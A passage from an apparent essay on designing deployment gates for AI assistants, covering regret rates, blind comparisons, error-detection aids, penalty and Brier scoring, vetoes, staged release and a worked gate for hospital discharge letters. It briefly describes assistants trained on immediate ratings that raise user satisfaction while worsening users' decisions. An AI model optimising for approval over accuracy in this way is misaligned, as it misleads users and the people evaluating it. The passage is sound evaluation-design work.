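| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A gate that used the first rating would not have distinguished the two versions. The second rating was more than a point higher for the better version. For the version trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome did not correlate significantly with the decision's true value.

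The result is also relevant to the claim that selection lowers reliability. In simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true value of users' decisions fell. However, the training data came from simulated buyers, and the assistants were small models.

A deployment gate can use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, but it has to wait for them. Shoppers in the experiment learned at once whether their television was 8K, while an insurer may wait months to learn that a claim was mishandled. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect need a more elaborate method. Some outcomes are also never observed. Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a gate needs enough of them for good and bad luck to average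 out.

### Comparing content without style

In the worked model, correcting for appearance made the winner much more reliable without improving users' judgement. A blind comparison tries to make the same correction in practice. Evaluators see answers from two systems without knowing which system wrote which. The answers have the same layout and tone and about the same length, so any difference between them is mainly in content.

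Evaluators can favour an answer for its style even when the systems' names are hidden. Sabouri and colleagues labelled eight styles of advice only with neutral animal pictures, and participants still preferred one that did not reliably improve their accuracy. To remove differences in style, an organisation can have a separate model rewrite both answers to the same length and format, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their neutral assistant. It can then check that the rewrites have not changed any facts.

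However, rewriting may delete a warning that made one answer longer and better, or turn "probably" into "is". It also doesn't correct errors in the content, so evaluators still need the source documents to find them. Since users will read the original wording, the organisation has to test separately whether that wording misleads them.

### Helping evaluators notice errors

Another approach is to raise the detection rate. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested ways to do this with doctors making diagnoses and other people answering science questions. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI adviser. When the adviser gave a wrong answer that differed from a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor switched to it 26% of the time if trust was high and 8% if trust was lower.

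When their trust was above 8 out of 10, some participants also saw reasons why the adviser might be wrong. This reduced overreliance in those cases by 10–23%. Showing such reasons every time helped less, and when the adviser was overconfident, it left highly trusting users worse off than no help. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

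Knowing when trust is high is the hardest part to copy. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately from people's behaviour, so an organisation would have to keep asking people how much they trust the system. Their participants also learned after each case whether the adviser had been right, and most office staff do not get that feedback.

Evaluators can also use critiques from another AI system. In the teaching-video study, an AI reviewer pointed out that one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake all 12 raters had accepted. After raters saw the reviewer's comments, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though some of the gain may have come from practice, since the study had no comparison group. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models tend to catch different errors, so several critics should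 find more errors than one would, though there may be kinds of error that all of them miss.

Reviewers may not catch more errors just by trying harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A tool for reviewing letters might therefore open the source of each date and amount instead of asking the reviewer to read carefully.

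A gate can overstate how many errors users will catch if its evaluators have help that users won't have after deployment. Evaluators with critics and extra time may catch 80% of errors in the test, while ordinary users catch 20% of the same errors at work. An organisation should give its auditors all the help it can, but measure users' detection rate under normal working conditions.

### Giving credit for doubt

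A gate based on approval can penalise a system for admitting ignorance, but a scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers can reverse this. In the earlier example, the assistant that guesses gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while the cautious version gives 80 right answers and says "I don't know" 20 times. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, the guesser scores 85 − (15 × 3) = 40 and the cautious version scores 80.

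With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only when the system is more than 75% sure. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) sets the threshold at *t*, so the organisation can choose a threshold based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A trivia quiz needs no penalty, but a question about a drug dose might justify a penalty of 99, which sets the threshold at 99%.

If a system states its confidence as a percentage, the Brier score, originally developed for weather forecasts, serves the same purpose. For each answer, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A guesser that states 100% confidence in all 100 answers gets a total of 15. If it states 25% confidence in the 20 answers it guessed, the total falls to 3.75, even though its answers are the same.

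The rule needs cases with known answers, and it doesn't make users like the cautious system more. A system can also flag too much. If it flags every line of a letter for checking, staff will ignore the flags, as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false. The gate should therefore record how often the system flags correct statements as well as how often it flags errors.

### Writing the rules before the results

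The remaining remedies restrict the people who run the gate. One is a veto condition, a rule that blocks a release however good the other results are, such as "no release if the system invents a legal clause in the test". The rule is written before anyone knows which system it will block. OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a launch is a looser version of this.

Each added veto makes it more likely that a good system will be rejected by chance. If a good system has a 5% chance of triggering each of ten independent vetoes, it has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. An organisation should therefore reserve vetoes for serious harm. A veto also fails if nobody has to act on it. GAO found that TSA neither required airports to carry out the recommendations from its covert tests nor tracked whether they did.

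An organisation should also limit repeated attempts, because each one gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5% over five attempts, each attempt must be strict enough to pass a bad system only about 1% of the time. A stricter test rejects more good systems unless it also checks more cases, so allowing more attempts means checking more cases in each one.

A customer can't see how many versions a vendor tried in private, so the version on offer may have been chosen because it happened to do well on the vendor's cases. Testing it on new cases that the vendor hasn't seen removes most of the benefit of that luck. But a version that is better at convincing people will keep that advantage on the new cases.

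### Releasing in stages, with outside evaluators

Even a good gate will pass some bad systems, but a staged release limits the harm they do. If 1% of the letters a system writes contain a serious error, a first stage of 200 letters will produce about 2 bad letters, while an immediate release to an office that sends 10,000 a month will produce about 100 in the first month. Each stage needs to last long enough for errors to surface, and someone needs to audit a random sample of the letters. Otherwise, the organisation will learn only whether users approve of the system.

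The organisation also needs to rehearse withdrawing the assistant. OpenAI had a previous version to restore, but an office that has stopped writing its own letters may no longer be able to write them, so the rehearsal should include a day's work without the assistant. Keeping some randomly chosen work free of AI maintains the staff's skills and lets the organisation compare work done with and without AI. METR lost that comparison when its programmers refused to work without AI.

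Another weakness is that the people running a test often want the system to pass. Independent evaluators address this. In 2015 the TSA concluded that one of its covert testing programmes had been unreliable and had probably made its officers look better than they were. Among other changes, it hired a contractor to validate the results independently. Outsiders cost money and know less about the work than the people who do it. They may also depend on the vendor for access or future contracts, and they too can be fooled by a fluent error if they don't have the source documents.

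### A gate for hospital discharge letters

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a letter to the patient's other doctors explaining what happened, which medicines to continue and what to do next. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that drafts these letters for doctors to correct and sign.

Physicians' approval would be a poor guide to the accuracy of AI chart summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but inaccuracies were common. One summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". Physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Missing information is harder to catch because a doctor has to know the case to notice it, while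 an invented fact can be noticed by reading the summary.

Perfection would be the wrong standard, however. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that conventional reports are often incomplete or late. The hospital should therefore compare letters that doctors have signed after using the assistant with letters they wrote themselves. Suppose 5% of doctors' own letters contain a serious error, and the hospital tests two assistants:

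| | Drafts with a serious error | Share that doctors catch | Signed letters with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| Second assistant | 7% | 10% | 6.3% |
| No assistant | | | 5% |

The second assistant writes more accurate drafts but leads to worse letters. Doctors would probably also prefer it, because they would notice only 7 errors in 1,000 drafts, compared with 70 from the first. Testing only the drafts or surveying the doctors would therefore lead to choosing the wrong assistant.

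The following gate is designed to distinguish systems that are reliable from systems that only look reliable. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital would set them from its own records.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for continuing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A safety group writes the error categories, thresholds and vetoes | The group signs and dates them | Safety group |
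| Past cases | Reviewers check 300 AI drafts and the 300 letters that doctors wrote for the same patients, in one format and without knowing which is which | At most 15% of drafts have a serious error | Independent reviewers |
| Planted errors | Doctors correct drafts about past patients, 100 of which contain known errors | Doctors catch at least half of the serious ones | Independent reviewers |
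| Live trial | On two wards, chance decides which discharges get an AI draft; reviewers check 500 signed letters of each kind | AI-assisted letters have no more serious errors than the others | Safety group |
| Users' verdict | Doctors on those wards report on workload, fit and whether they want the assistant | Most want to keep it | Ward doctors |
| Expansion | The hospital adds a few wards at a time and checks 100 random letters a month | No veto, and a successful rehearsal without the assistant | Safety group |

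The safety group should include a pharmacist, a hospital doctor and a family doctor who receives such letters, but nobody from the vendor and nobody whose budget depends on the purchase. Its error form could follow the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, which sets out seven categories in advance, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, unclear language and contradictions. The treating physician completes the form in that study, but the hospital's reviewers should be people who did not sign the letter. They can ask the treating doctor about anything missing from the record. They need to read the whole letter because *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, found that different types of error may occur in different places.

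The planted errors should go in a training copy of the records system, so that none can reach a real patient, and should appear after doctors have used the assistant long enough to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

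With the figures above, the second assistant should fail the planted-error test if the planted errors resemble its own. If they are too obvious, it will reach the live trial, where it has about a 20% chance of passing by luck, while the first assistant has about a 95% chance of passing. If the second assistant does pass, the monthly checks could still catch it.

One veto might apply if the assistant adds a medicine the patient is allergic to and the letter is signed with the error still in it. A single case would stop the expansion until the group understood the cause. But finding no such case would prove little, since 500 letters without this error rule out only rates above about 1 in 170. For errors rarer than that, software that checks every letter against the patient's allergy record is a better defence. A vendor that fails could try again once within a year, with new cases.

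Users' confidence still matters, but it can't override a failed safety test. Doctors decide how the drafts should look, which wards they suit, and which of the systems that passed to buy, if any.

Users are well placed to judge whether a tool fits their work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted to patients' messages. Changes to the system's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. The low usage rate showed, without an audit, that the tool fitted the work badly, but a high rate would not have shown that the drafts were accurate.

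### Whether such gates are too slow

The strongest argument against this gate is that patients and staff miss the benefits of a good assistant while it runs. Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year and the gate delays general use by three months. If the candidate is like the first assistant, the delay leads to about 100 more letters with serious errors, because 5% of the 5,000 letters sent in that time have them instead of 3%. If the candidate is like the second assistant, releasing it without a gate adds about 260 such letters a year.

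Over one year, a gate that always decided correctly would therefore prevent more errors than it caused only if a candidate had more than about a 28% chance of being like the second. Over five years, the threshold falls to 7%, because the delay happens once while a bad assistant keeps making errors. This assumes that nobody would otherwise discover the problem, which is plausible if doctors catch only a tenth of the errors. A hospital should use a shorter gate if it has good reason to think that most candidates are safe and that it would quickly notice a bad one.

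The staff time is easier to justify. The reviewers in this gate spend 400 hours checking 1,600 letters, at 15 minutes each. An assistant that saved ten minutes a letter would save about 3,300 hours a year, but the hospital would have to measure that saving as well. Correcting an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one, according to a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Systems that seem equally good can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

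The hospital can speed up the gate without going back to relying on user approval. It can reuse the test on past cases for each update, as long as the vendor never sees the cases, and it can run the planted-error test while it prepares the live trial. It can also skip most of the stages for tools whose mistakes are obvious and easy to fix, such as one that formats a list of appointments. Users notice nearly every error these tools make, so their approval is good evidence of reliability.
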